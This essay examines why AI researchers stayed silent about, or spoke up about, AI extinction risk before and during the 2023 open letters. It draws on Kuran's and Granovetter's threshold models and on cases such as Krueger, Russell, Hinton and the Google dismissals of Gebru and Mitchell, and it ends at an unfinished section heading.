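# Why AI researchers voiced or withheld their concerns about AI risk

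## How can many researchers share a worry that few of them voice?

In 2023 many of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) warned in public that the technology could one day cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction. Some had been saying so for years. Others had spent long careers in the field without giving such a warning, or had said that the danger was very far away. When many people start to say something within a few months of each other, they may have thought it all along. Social scientists have studied this possibility in strikes, riots and revolutions. Their work helps with the AI case, although it differs in some important ways.

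### The 2023 wave

The wave began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced GPT-4, then its most powerful language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code). The letter's signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed. One was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks on which modern AI rests, who signed that day according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded.

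On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, confirmed that he had left Google. CNN reported that he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company.

Then, on 30 May, a second non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) with them and led AI research at Meta, had not signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader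 from Meta had. On 1 November, the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit, where officials, company heads and researchers discussed whether the world needed an international body to govern AI.

"AI risk" can mean almost anything that might go wrong with an AI system. The Center for AI Safety sorts the dangers into eight categories. The Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), picked out AI-designed chemical weapons, personalised disinformation, complete human dependence on machines, and artificial minds that develop beyond human control. The wave concerned the severe end of this range, the possibility that advanced AI, through loss of control or misuse, kills a very large number of people or permanently ends human control over the future. Some critics resented the separation of these risks from the harms AI already causes. Ahmed (2023),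 in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, objected that the summit's idea of safety left out people who had lost state benefits, or refugees who had been refused asylum, because of an AI system's mistakes.

### Private belief and public speech

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He added that many people, even inside the field, wrongly believed that "there only are a handful of doomers". Hendrycks had organised the statement and had an interest in describing it this way, so his account is weak evidence. His first claim is about people who hid their views and his second is about people who misjudged the views of others, so it helps to have separate terms for the two.

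Most of the terms come from the economist Timur Kuran. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) set out to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including the revolutionaries. His explanation starts from the difference between a person's private preference, the position she would take in a secret ballot, and her public preference, the position she declares. Preference falsification is declaring a preference other than one's own because of social pressure. For instance, when the Shah founded a political party four years before the Iranian revolution, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join it, though it later emerged that many of them resented having to.

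Knowledge falsification is Kuran's companion term for misstating what one knows or believes, again because of social pressure. Self-censorship is keeping quiet about a view without stating a false one. Suppose a researcher privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five and would like the field to slow down. If she tells a journalist that the field should press ahead at full speed, she falsifies a preference. If she says that the danger is science fiction, she falsifies her knowledge. If she does not return the journalist's call, she censors herself. If most of her colleagues share her worry and also ignore the journalist, each of them may conclude from the others' silence that nobody else is worried. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people hold a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do.

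Soares (2025) describes a similar case from Washington in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. At a dinner with an elected official, he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iranians design nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares campaigns on the issue and was promoting a book about it, and one dinner proves little, but the guests had evidently underestimated how worried the official was.

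Correcting pluralistic ignorance may take more than each person learning what the others think. Suppose two researchers are both worried, and each would speak if the other did. Each reads the same confidential poll and learns that the other is worried, but neither knows whether the other has read it. The first researcher therefore cannot count on the second to speak, since the second may still think she is alone. They lack common knowledge, which is a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. A list of names on a public web page comes close to supplying it, since each signatory can see the list and can see that the others see it. The preamble to the extinction-risk statement lists creating common knowledge among the statement's purposes, along with making it easier to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

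Kuran built his theory for political regimes, which people like or dislike. The statement that AI could cause human extinction is a factual claim, so knowledge falsification is the closer concept. Many researchers who said nothing may simply have disagreed with the claim. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. The survey found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned. That could mean that the research persuades people, or that worried people go and read it. In either case, much of the field's silence came from people who had no worry to hide.

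Other people's statements are also evidence for a belief in a way they are not for a preference. If Hinton announces that he fears the technology, a younger researcher may reasonably come to think the danger more likely. Kuran takes private preferences as given in his model. That assumption is doubtful for beliefs, because a wave of warnings can create some of the worry it appears to reveal. A poll taken after the wave therefore cannot measure how many people were worried before it.

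Finally, a researcher who worries about AI risk may still oppose a particular proposal to reduce it. She might be convinced that AI could end civilisation but oppose a six-month pause, perhaps because she expects less careful laboratories to ignore it. Her name would then be missing from the pause letter, though neither fear of speaking out nor doubt about the risk kept her from signing.

Silence is also a milder act than falsification, and weaker evidence of what someone thinks. In Kuran's theory, people who falsify their preferences suffer because they compromise their integrity, and they suffer more the further their words are from their thoughts. Someone who merely keeps quiet suffers less and can presumably go on for longer. An observer can prove falsification by comparing a person's public denial with their documented private worry. But a researcher who has never mentioned extinction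 may be frightened for her job, may think the topic is outside her competence, or may never have been asked.

### When does a person speak?

The sociologist Mark Granovetter offered a simple account of how such silences end. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) considers choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where what each person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others have joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will, because only then does she expect to gain more than she loses by acting. Rioting gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police can arrest only so many people. The same is true of strikes, and Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it.

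Kuran opens up the threshold and shows what goes into it. In his model a person weighs two satisfactions. One is reputation, which depends on how many others take the same side in public. The other is integrity, which is greatest when she says exactly what she thinks. Let x stand for her private view, running from 0 (wholly with the prevailing opinion) to 1 (wholly with the dissenters), and let S stand for the share of people she expects to side with the dissenters. She dissents when

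F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

where F is the reputational reward for dissenting, f the reward for conforming, and N the satisfaction of integrity. Rearranging gives

N(x) − N(1 − x) > f(1 − S) − F(S)

The left-hand side is her private gain from candour, and the right-hand side is the resulting loss of reputation. As S rises, the conformists have less to offer her and the dissenters have more, so the loss shrinks and may eventually become a gain. Her threshold is the value of S at which the two sides are equal.

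Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons. A researcher who is very worried about the danger but has a mortgage and a nervous employer may need five others to speak first, and so may a mildly concerned professor with nothing at stake. The order in which people speak is therefore a poor guide to how worried they are.

Ten researchers might all be privately worried, with thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The two with a threshold of 1 would each speak if one other person did. Since nobody has, all ten stay silent, and outsiders see no sign that they are worried.

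Then one of those two retires. Her employer can no longer punish her, so her threshold drops from 1 to 0 and she gives an interview. The colleague whose threshold is 1 then speaks too. Two speakers are enough for the next person, three for the one after, and so on until all ten have spoken. The nine who followed the retiree did so without any change in their opinions or circumstances.

If the researcher whose threshold was 2 were slightly more timid and needed three others to speak first, the process would stop almost at once. The retired researcher would speak and one colleague would follow, but everyone else would be waiting for a third person to speak.

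| Thresholds of the ten researchers | Average threshold | Number who end up speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 2 |

The averages hardly differ, and the silent group has the same average as the group with two speakers. The outcome depends on whether the sequence of thresholds has a gap. Granovetter's general equation sets the share of people acting at the next moment equal to the share whose thresholds are at or below the share acting now. The process ends when the share acting stops changing. In his own example, a hundred people in a square have thresholds from 0 to 99, and all of them end up rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, one person breaks a window while the others look on. He remarks that newspapers would describe the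 first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, though the two crowds are almost identical. He concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what a group does.

If all ten members of the silent group had spoken on the same morning, each would have seen nine others speaking. That would have been enough for even the most cautious of them, and none would have had a reason to take it back. So complete silence and complete candour are both stable for the same people with the same opinions, and which one prevails depends on what each person expects the others to do. This is one reason an organiser might collect signatures quietly and publish them all at once.

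Kuran finds the same structure in larger populations. In one of his worked cases, silence is stable, and so is dissent by 80 per cent of people. People move from silence to dissent only if they come to expect that more than half will dissent. In a second case, the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters, so the tipping point falls from a half to a fifth, and once expectations pass it, everyone dissents. In both cases, an observer beforehand sees unanimous support for the existing order and cannot tell how close that order is to collapse. Kuran told Yascha Mounk in an interview that nobody would have trouble seeing such changes coming if people's preferences were written on their foreheads.

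Some features of these models fit AI researchers badly. The ten-person example counts every voice equally, but a warning from Hinton has more influence than one from a doctoral student. Kuran allows for this by giving people different weights, which can change the result. If the first speaker in the group that stalled at two counted as two people, the total would reach three when her colleague joined, closing the gap, and all ten would end up speaking. Kuran also assumes that no one person's declaration noticeably affects the outcome, so people consider only reputation and integrity. That is reasonable for one Iranian among millions, but less so for a Turing Award winner, who might expect to change what a government does and so have another reason to speak.

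People also don't follow their thresholds mechanically. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness to individual behaviour in Granovetter's model and found that it made the results less sensitive to small differences in the make-up of the group. A rough explanation is that someone waiting for three others to speak may one day lose patience after only two have spoken and speak herself, which lets the process continue past the gap. Real groups are therefore probably less sensitive to such differences than the table suggests. Over several years, a group of worried people would probably start speaking up by chance, so a long silence is slightly better evidence that people aren't worried than the bare model implies.

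### Five explanations of a sudden wave

The threshold models take people's private views as given, so they cannot show whether people in a real case had long held their views or had recently formed them. At least five explanations fit a burst of public warnings like that of 2023, and they imply different results for an honest, anonymous survey of the same people a year or two earlier.

Researchers may have spoken up because doing so had come to seem less risky. On this account, they had been worried for some time but kept quiet because they expected to suffer for speaking. Then retirement, a secure post or a change in what their colleagues thought respectable reduced the risk. Kuran attributes the revolutions in France and Iran largely to a similar drop in risk, as each government had relaxed its repression shortly before it fell. If this account is right, private worry should have been high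 before the wave and risen little during it, and the first to speak should mostly be people whose own risk had recently fallen or had always been low.

Alternatively, people may have learned that others agreed with them. This explanation also requires that many people were privately worried before the wave, and an ordinary survey could not tell whether this happened or speaking out became less risky. A meta-question, which asks respondents to predict how others will answer, could. If pluralistic ignorance kept people silent, then before the wave respondents should have greatly underestimated how many others were worried, and afterwards their predictions should have been closer to the truth. People whose jobs and contracts had not changed should have joined in once they saw others' names. Kuran adds that news that others agree can start a revolution only where enough people are privately ready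 for one. Otherwise, no change in expectations, however large, will have a lasting effect.

A third possibility is that researchers thought AI was harmless, or at least controllable, until they used the language models of late 2022 and early 2023. If so, private worry should have been low before then and risen together with public worry, in anonymous answers as much as in signed ones. Researchers who had little to fear from speaking, such as those already retired, should have been as unconcerned in earlier years as everyone else.

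Here the AI case may differ from Kuran's theory, in which a change in private views can prepare the way for a revolution but cannot start one. He reaches that conclusion because dissenting alone is so dangerous in his examples that even the most convinced opponents will not go first. A scientist in Toronto or Montreal who warned about AI did not face the Shah's police, and a strong enough new conviction might have led some of them to speak. In the ten-person example, the first researcher's threshold fell from 1 to 0 because she retired, but it could equally have fallen because she tried GPT-4 and was alarmed. The other nine researchers and the newspapers would have responded in the same way.

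The fourth explanation is that some researchers changed their minds about when the danger would arrive. A researcher may have believed for decades that machines more intelligent than people would be dangerous, but expected them long after her own death. If she then decides that they may arrive in ten years, her old belief becomes urgent. She had stayed silent because there seemed to be no hurry, not because she was afraid or misrepresenting her views. Hinton's account of himself partly fits this explanation. He told the New York Times, in remarks that CNN repeated, that he had thought such systems were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. In a 2021 speech, he had said that a robot takeover was "a very long way off". The speech is better evidence than his later account because it does not depend on his memory, although he was still working for Google when he gave it.

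If urgency is the explanation, researchers' answers before the wave should depend heavily on which question they were asked. Many would have said yes if asked whether AI could ever cause a catastrophe, but would have given distant dates if asked when. By 2023, the dates should have moved closer, while the answers to the first question should have stayed about the same. A survey that asked only one of these questions could make the same people look like long-standing worriers or recent converts, depending on which one it asked.

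The fifth explanation is that little changed among researchers, but in 2023 reporters began to pay attention to warnings that people had been issuing for years. The pause letter's footnotes give this some support. They cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), all of which discuss the danger at length. The warnings had also become more respectable before 2023. *Book Review: Human Compatible*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, remarked that Bostrom had taken a risk with a "crazy-sounding warning", whereas Russell, a famous professor, had written a "bizarrely normal, respectable book". The evidence about the coverage itself is weaker. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complained that credulous reporting on existential risk had reached the mainstream, but this is one critic's impression rather than a count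 of articles.

On this last account, neither private opinion nor public speech changed much, so older books, lectures and interviews should show the same people voicing the same concerns. This holds for Russell, whose book came out four years before he signed the extinction-risk statement, but it cannot hold for anyone without such a record. Press coverage may also have influenced researchers, since one who was already worried could learn from it that eminent colleagues agreed with her.

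All five explanations would have produced much the same headlines in the spring of 2023. Telling them apart requires answers that people gave before the wave, preferably in confidence. A small poll used a design that can detect a real change of belief. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University questioned the audience anonymously before and after it, and matched the two sets of answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average estimate of the risk among 89 people rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Because the answers were anonymous, greater willingness to speak openly cannot easily explain the rise, although some participants may have wanted to please their hosts. The participants had chosen to attend and were mostly from outside universities, so the results cannot be applied to AI researchers. But putting the same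 questions to the same few hundred researchers in the autumn of 2022 and again in the summer of 2023 would have helped greatly in establishing whether their beliefs were new or old.

People's later accounts of their earlier views are a weaker substitute. Kuran warns that after a revolution it becomes prudent for people to exaggerate their part in it, and that many will claim to have lost faith in the old order earlier than they did. A researcher who was unconcerned in 2019 might likewise come to remember having doubts, and she need not be lying. A scientist who did have doubts might instead hide them, since saying that new evidence changed her mind avoids the question of why she did not speak sooner.

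Signatures raise a similar difficulty. In *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), Kuran points out that joining a riot shows that a man would rather riot than not, but not that he wants the government to fall. Signing a statement likewise shows only that a person preferred to sign. Some critics thought the company executives who signed had commercial reasons, and one critic, in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, called the statement "self-serving hype". If those critics were right, the executives were overstating their private worry, which is the opposite of the falsification Hendrycks described. Junior researchers may also find it easier to profess a worry than to question it once eminent people have made it respectable.

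The same explanation need not apply to everyone. The first of the ten researchers might have changed her mind last month, while the other nine might have been worried for a decade. Her change of mind would then explain why the wave began when it did, but most of its size would come from worries the others already had.

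## What did it cost to voice concern before 2023?

Thresholds depend on what people expect to lose. Before 2023, a researcher who talked about an AI catastrophe could fear that colleagues would laugh at her, reviewers and hiring committees would take her less seriously, her supervisor would disapprove, funders would go elsewhere, or her employer would fire her. She might also fear for the field's reputation. Much of the evidence is testimony, and hindsight can distort memories of hardship as easily as memories of belief, so accounts written before the 2023 wave deserve more weight.

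### Ridicule

The best-known put-down came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then moved to Baidu, the Chinese search company. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working to combat overpopulation on Mars. He argued that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and said he didn't know how anyone could work on it productively now. He was more worried about jobs. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article drawn from his book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. But Ng's joke was much easier to repeat than either man's argument, and it presumably made the subject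 more embarrassing to raise.

David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, describes being ridiculed in *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir he wrote around 2026. He recalls having drinks with his labmates around 2013, when he was a new master's student in Montreal, and being asked what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Krueger said that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He remembers almost everyone he talked to in that period mocking him or accusing him of fear-mongering. By 2016, according to the memoir's second part, polite indifference had largely replaced open mockery. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say "That's cool" and describe their own research.

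The memoir also reproduces an email that Krueger sent to his research group in about 2015, which is better evidence than his memory. He wrote that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". He was trying to persuade sceptical colleagues and had reason to make the subject sound respectable, but the remark suggests that scorn was not universal. In December 2015, Conn (2015) wrote in *The AI Wars* that few AI researchers had been worried about safety at the start of the year, and that this "all changed quickly". Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had helped cause the change. Ridicule was probably worst until about 2015 and milder after that.

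Concern about AI risk was still not always taken seriously in the spring of 2023. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, she could not suppress a laugh. Krueger (2023) used the episode in *Facing AI Extinction*, published that April, to ask why more experts weren't speaking out.

### The reputation of the subject, and of the field

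The philosopher Huw Price had a theory of how a subject gets into this position. In 2012, while planning the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the investor Jaan Tallinn, he told Rees that some of their proposed topics had a poor reputation, and called them "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered. Price (2022) tells the story from memory ten years later in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, but he published it more than a year before the wave.

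Price calls the mechanism a reputation trap. Once a topic has a bad enough reputation, anyone who considers it with an open mind risks acquiring the same reputation, so respectable scientists stay away. The people already working on it cannot argue their way out of the trap, because nobody respectable will listen to them. In the terms of the threshold models, each person's reputational loss is large as long as the only other speakers have no reputation left to lose. Price and his colleagues hoped Cambridge's standing would help counter this. When the centre held a workshop on the problem in 2017, the speakers who felt they had encountered it in their own work included one from the field of AI risk.

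His main example, though, is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can produce useful heat at around room temperature, which most physicists reject. He concedes that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. Researchers who shun a topic may be acting on prejudice, or they may have examined the arguments and found them poor. People inside the trap will find it hard to tell which, as will anyone who reads their testimony later.

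In the 2019 article, Russell also suspected AI researchers of "tribalism", an instinct to defend their field against what looked like an attack. His evidence was a report by AI100, a long-running study of the field, which said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He found it strange that AI researchers would defend AI by saying it would never succeed. He also quoted Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had likened warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to weavers' attacks on mechanical looms, and Mark Zuckerberg, who said that people arguing against AI were arguing against safer cars. A researcher who spoke up could therefore expect some colleagues to treat her as disloyal. Russell was a party to the dispute, and the charge of tribalism is his guess at other people's motives, but the remarks he quotes are on the record and date from before the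 wave.

Some researchers saw the silence as a hazard. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, listed ways discussion of extinction risk could break down. Too many false alarms might make the subject look inflammatory, and its resemblance to science fiction might stop people from taking it seriously. They cited work suggesting that climate scientists understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. They also called for measures that attend to whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly, to each other and to the public, and said social scientists might usefully study the problem.

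### Careers and money

Krueger's supervisor in Montreal was Yoshua Bengio, who later signed both 2023 statements. Around 2015, by Krueger's account, Bengio thought the worries in the press came from people who "read too much science fiction". He went on Radio Canada to play them down, and sent the broadcast to his research group. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread had 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

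Krueger took a risk when, as a master's student, he contradicted his supervisor, Bengio, in front of the whole laboratory. Bengio disapproved and argued back, but this did not stop Krueger's career. He stayed at the same institute for his doctorate, and by January 2023, two months before the pause letter, he was an assistant professor at Cambridge with seven doctoral students. *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination* (Trazzi, 2023) reports him saying that he had hired people who understood the problem and cared about it. Other students may have had less tolerant supervisors or been less persistent themselves.

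Before 2023, Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, asked a broader range of people. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, most of them with doctoral students. People told him that working on AI safety was a risk to their careers, because they might not be able to publish or other academics might not take them seriously. He found that listeners took him less seriously when he opened with human extinction than when he opened with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding why a neural network behaves as it does.

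Hobbhahn's report is the best pre-2023 evidence that academics feared for their careers, but it has two limits. First, the fear was mainly about changing one's research topic. A doctoral student who moves into a small field with few publication venues may suffer for it even if nobody disapproves of her opinions, but she can tell a colleague she is worried without publishing any less. Second, Hobbhahn reports what people expected, and he names nobody who had a paper rejected or lost a post. Most of those he spoke to were more open to the subject than he had anticipated, and he thought the conversations had become much easier over three years. He found professors and postdoctoral researchers the most dismissive, though he had talked to only a handful of them. They review papers and make appointments, so the students' fears were at least reasonable.

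Krueger put it more strongly some time after 2023, when he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction risk had been a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field and that researchers had feared for their careers if they mentioned it. He was asking the committee to act on the risk, and a history of suppressed warnings helped his case. But he too described what researchers feared rather than actual harm to their careers.

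Some researchers did voice concern. In *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?*, an essay in an AI newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery, Rahtz (2017), a junior researcher, admits to "a persistent sense of unease" about the field he had recently joined. His unease was vaguer than a warning of extinction, but he evidently felt able to publish it under his own name.

The usual financial fear was that frightening the public would reduce funding for the whole field. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists this among the objections to raising the subject, under the label "Keep it Quiet". Because everyone's funding was at stake, researchers had a motive to discourage colleagues from speaking up. There is little sign that funding fell. Investment in AI grew enormously while Musk and Hawking were issuing their warnings. For the few who wanted to study the risk, speaking up could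 even bring in money. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the two established institutes working on the problem at about $1 million each. Musk had just given $10 million for research on it, five times their combined budgets.

### People who spoke early and did well

If speaking out had been ruinous, the people who did it first should have suffered most. The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) listed ten of them, all living researchers who had made strong public statements about superhuman AI or its dangers, in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He published the list in May 2015 to answer journalists who kept writing that real AI researchers weren't worried. It included Russell; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding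 what it does well). Not everyone on the list was warning of danger, since the roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the idea that robots would succeed us.

The list refutes the claim that a researcher who voiced concern about AI risk would always become an outcast. It cannot show that speaking out carried no career risk, because Alexander included only full professors at good universities and well-respected scientists in industry. Anyone who had spoken out as a student and failed to get a job would not be on it. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London who is on the list, showed some nervousness when he wrote on his website that he took the prospect of superhuman AI very seriously, "at the risk of going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles".

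Russell started to speak about AI risk in 2013, when he was already co-author of the field's main textbook. He went on to found a research centre on the problem at Berkeley, and by the end of 2023 he had given evidence to the US Senate twice (Russell, 2023, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*). In Krueger's part of the field, people responded by writing him off as "GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that machine learning had displaced. His job was never in danger, but the label gave the researchers he most needed to persuade a reason not to listen to him.

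Legg is a more telling case because he voiced concern before he was eminent. His doctoral thesis, finished in 2008, concluded that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power and that careful preparation might avert disaster. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for about $500 million. The founders made an AI ethics board one of their conditions for joining Google.

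OpenAI was founded partly on concern about AI risk. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he, Elon Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory that would develop AI safely, with pledges of $1 billion. Altman ran a firm that invested in start-ups and Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, so neither needed a hiring committee's approval. But the researchers who joined them, including Ilya Sutskever from Google, put their names to the organisation, and their careers flourished.

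Alexander also quotes a contrary remark by Russell, who said that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field needed to take the issue very seriously. This is hearsay from a campaigner, though it predates the wave by eight years. If he was right, some of the best-protected people in the field were censoring themselves. Few of them can have feared for their jobs, so they probably feared looking foolish or letting the field down.

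### Dismissals at Google

The clearest cases of people losing their jobs after a dispute over AI's dangers did not involve extinction risk. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote a paper about large language models, the technology behind GPT-4 and much of Google's own work. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that ever larger models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text from the web, and produce fluent prose that readers mistake for a sign of understanding.

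Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and on what grounds, and said she would arrange a date to leave if the company would not meet her conditions. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, criticising Google's treatment of women and minorities and telling colleagues that their diversity work was achieving nothing. At the start of December 2020, Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and cited her message to the list. Gebru said she had not resigned and Google had fired her. Weeks later, TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* still referred to Google "allegedly firing" her.

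Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant work, including research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that the authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline, when the company required two weeks. Gebru's supporters answered that reviewers routinely cleared papers at such short notice. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused but did not say that the company had been wrong to part with her.

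Mitchell defended Gebru in public. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its systems, and on 19 February it fired her. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. According to press reports, she had been using a script to search her old messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

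An outsider cannot settle either dispute. Google may have had sincere objections to the paper, and companies often dismiss employees who copy other people's data, whatever their opinions. But internal documents show that Google was also policing the tone of its research. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) revealed that the company had begun a special review of papers on "sensitive topics" and, in at least three cases, had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Three current employees told the reporters, Dave and Dastin, that the policy dated from June 2020, about six months before Gebru left. One senior manager told researchers writing a study on content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. Google declined to comment.

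The topics Reuters listed included bias in Google's services, face analysis, China, the oil industry and self-driving cars, but not loss of control over superintelligent machines. In 2020 a Google employee could worry openly about the distant future without criticising anything Google sold, and Google-owned DeepMind paid people to research the problem. It was harder to write about the flaws of large language models without criticising Google's products. By 2023 the most alarming systems were also the companies' main products, so employees who warned about language models were warning about what their employer sold, whichever danger they had in mind.

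Meredith Whittaker had already left Google by the time of these dismissals. She had helped organise the employee walkout of November 2018 and co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. In 2019 she told colleagues that she could stay at Google only if she would "abandon" her work on AI ethics and her role at the institute, according to the AI Now Institute's *Google walkout organizer leaves company after claims of retaliation*. Google denied retaliating against her.

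In early May 2023, just after confirming that he had left Google, Hinton told CNN that the concerns of Gebru and other critics were different from his. He considered them less serious for humanity's existence than the risk of machines becoming cleverer than people and taking over. In response, Whittaker told Fast Company a few days later that Gebru, Mitchell and others had taken risks while they still worked at Google, and that Hinton, whose support would have counted for a great deal, had not stood up for them. Hinton's remark explains why he focused elsewhere, but it doesn't excuse what Whittaker complained of, that he kept quiet while colleagues lost their jobs for criticising the company, because he could have objected to how Google treated them even if he thought their subject less important.

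### Who paid, and who expected to?

Employees who criticised their own company's technology or conduct had the most to fear. Gebru and Mitchell lost their positions within three months of each other, though the reasons are disputed. Both continued their careers, Mitchell at the AI company Hugging Face and Gebru at a research institute she founded.

Junior academics who worried about extinction faced ridicule until at least the mid-2010s, but the damage to their careers was mostly something they expected. No named researcher in this record lost a post for voicing that worry. This is only limited evidence that speaking out was safe, because there would be few such cases if fear kept nearly everyone quiet. The best evidence comes from people who spoke despite the fear, and Krueger and Legg both did well. They may have been unusually able or lucky, and a student in 2014 could not have known how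 their careers would turn out.

Established researchers had even less to lose. Some colleagues stopped listening to Russell, and Davison expected disapproval that does not seem to have hurt him. If many equally established researchers were worried and said nothing, embarrassment held them back more than any danger to their livelihoods, and they might have spoken up without embarrassment if a few respected researchers had done so first.

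## What changes when a researcher leaves an AI company?

Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he spoke freely about the dangers of AI, even though he was already a very well-established scientist. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) noted that he was 75 and had worked there part-time for a decade. Google had paid $44 million for a company he founded with two of his students, so he can hardly have feared for his livelihood.

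### Hinton's departure

The New York Times reported on Monday 1 May 2023 that Hinton had left Google a few days earlier. Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter in March, told the paper that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He said that a part of him now regretted his life's work. He thought Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, but Microsoft had since added a chatbot to its search engine and Google was racing to do the same. He said that scientists should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

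The same day, Hinton complained on Twitter that the article implied he had left in order to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could speak about AI without considering the company, and that "Google has acted very responsibly". CNN reported that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, praised Hinton's "decade of contributions" and said that Google remained committed to a responsible approach.

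Hinton said he had censored himself while at Google, but he did not claim that anyone there had told him to keep quiet. He apparently held back out of consideration for an employer he thought well of, and he continued to defend the company after he left. He did speak about some dangers while he worked there. In a 2021 speech he called the prospect of lethal autonomous weapons "terrifying", but such weapons had little to do with Google's search engine or its chatbots.

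Unlike the retiree in the example of the ten worried researchers, Hinton deliberately lowered his own threshold for speaking out, because he had something he wanted to say. A warning that follows a resignation may therefore express a new worry that caused the resignation, rather than an old one that the researcher had withheld because of the job.

### Could he have stayed?

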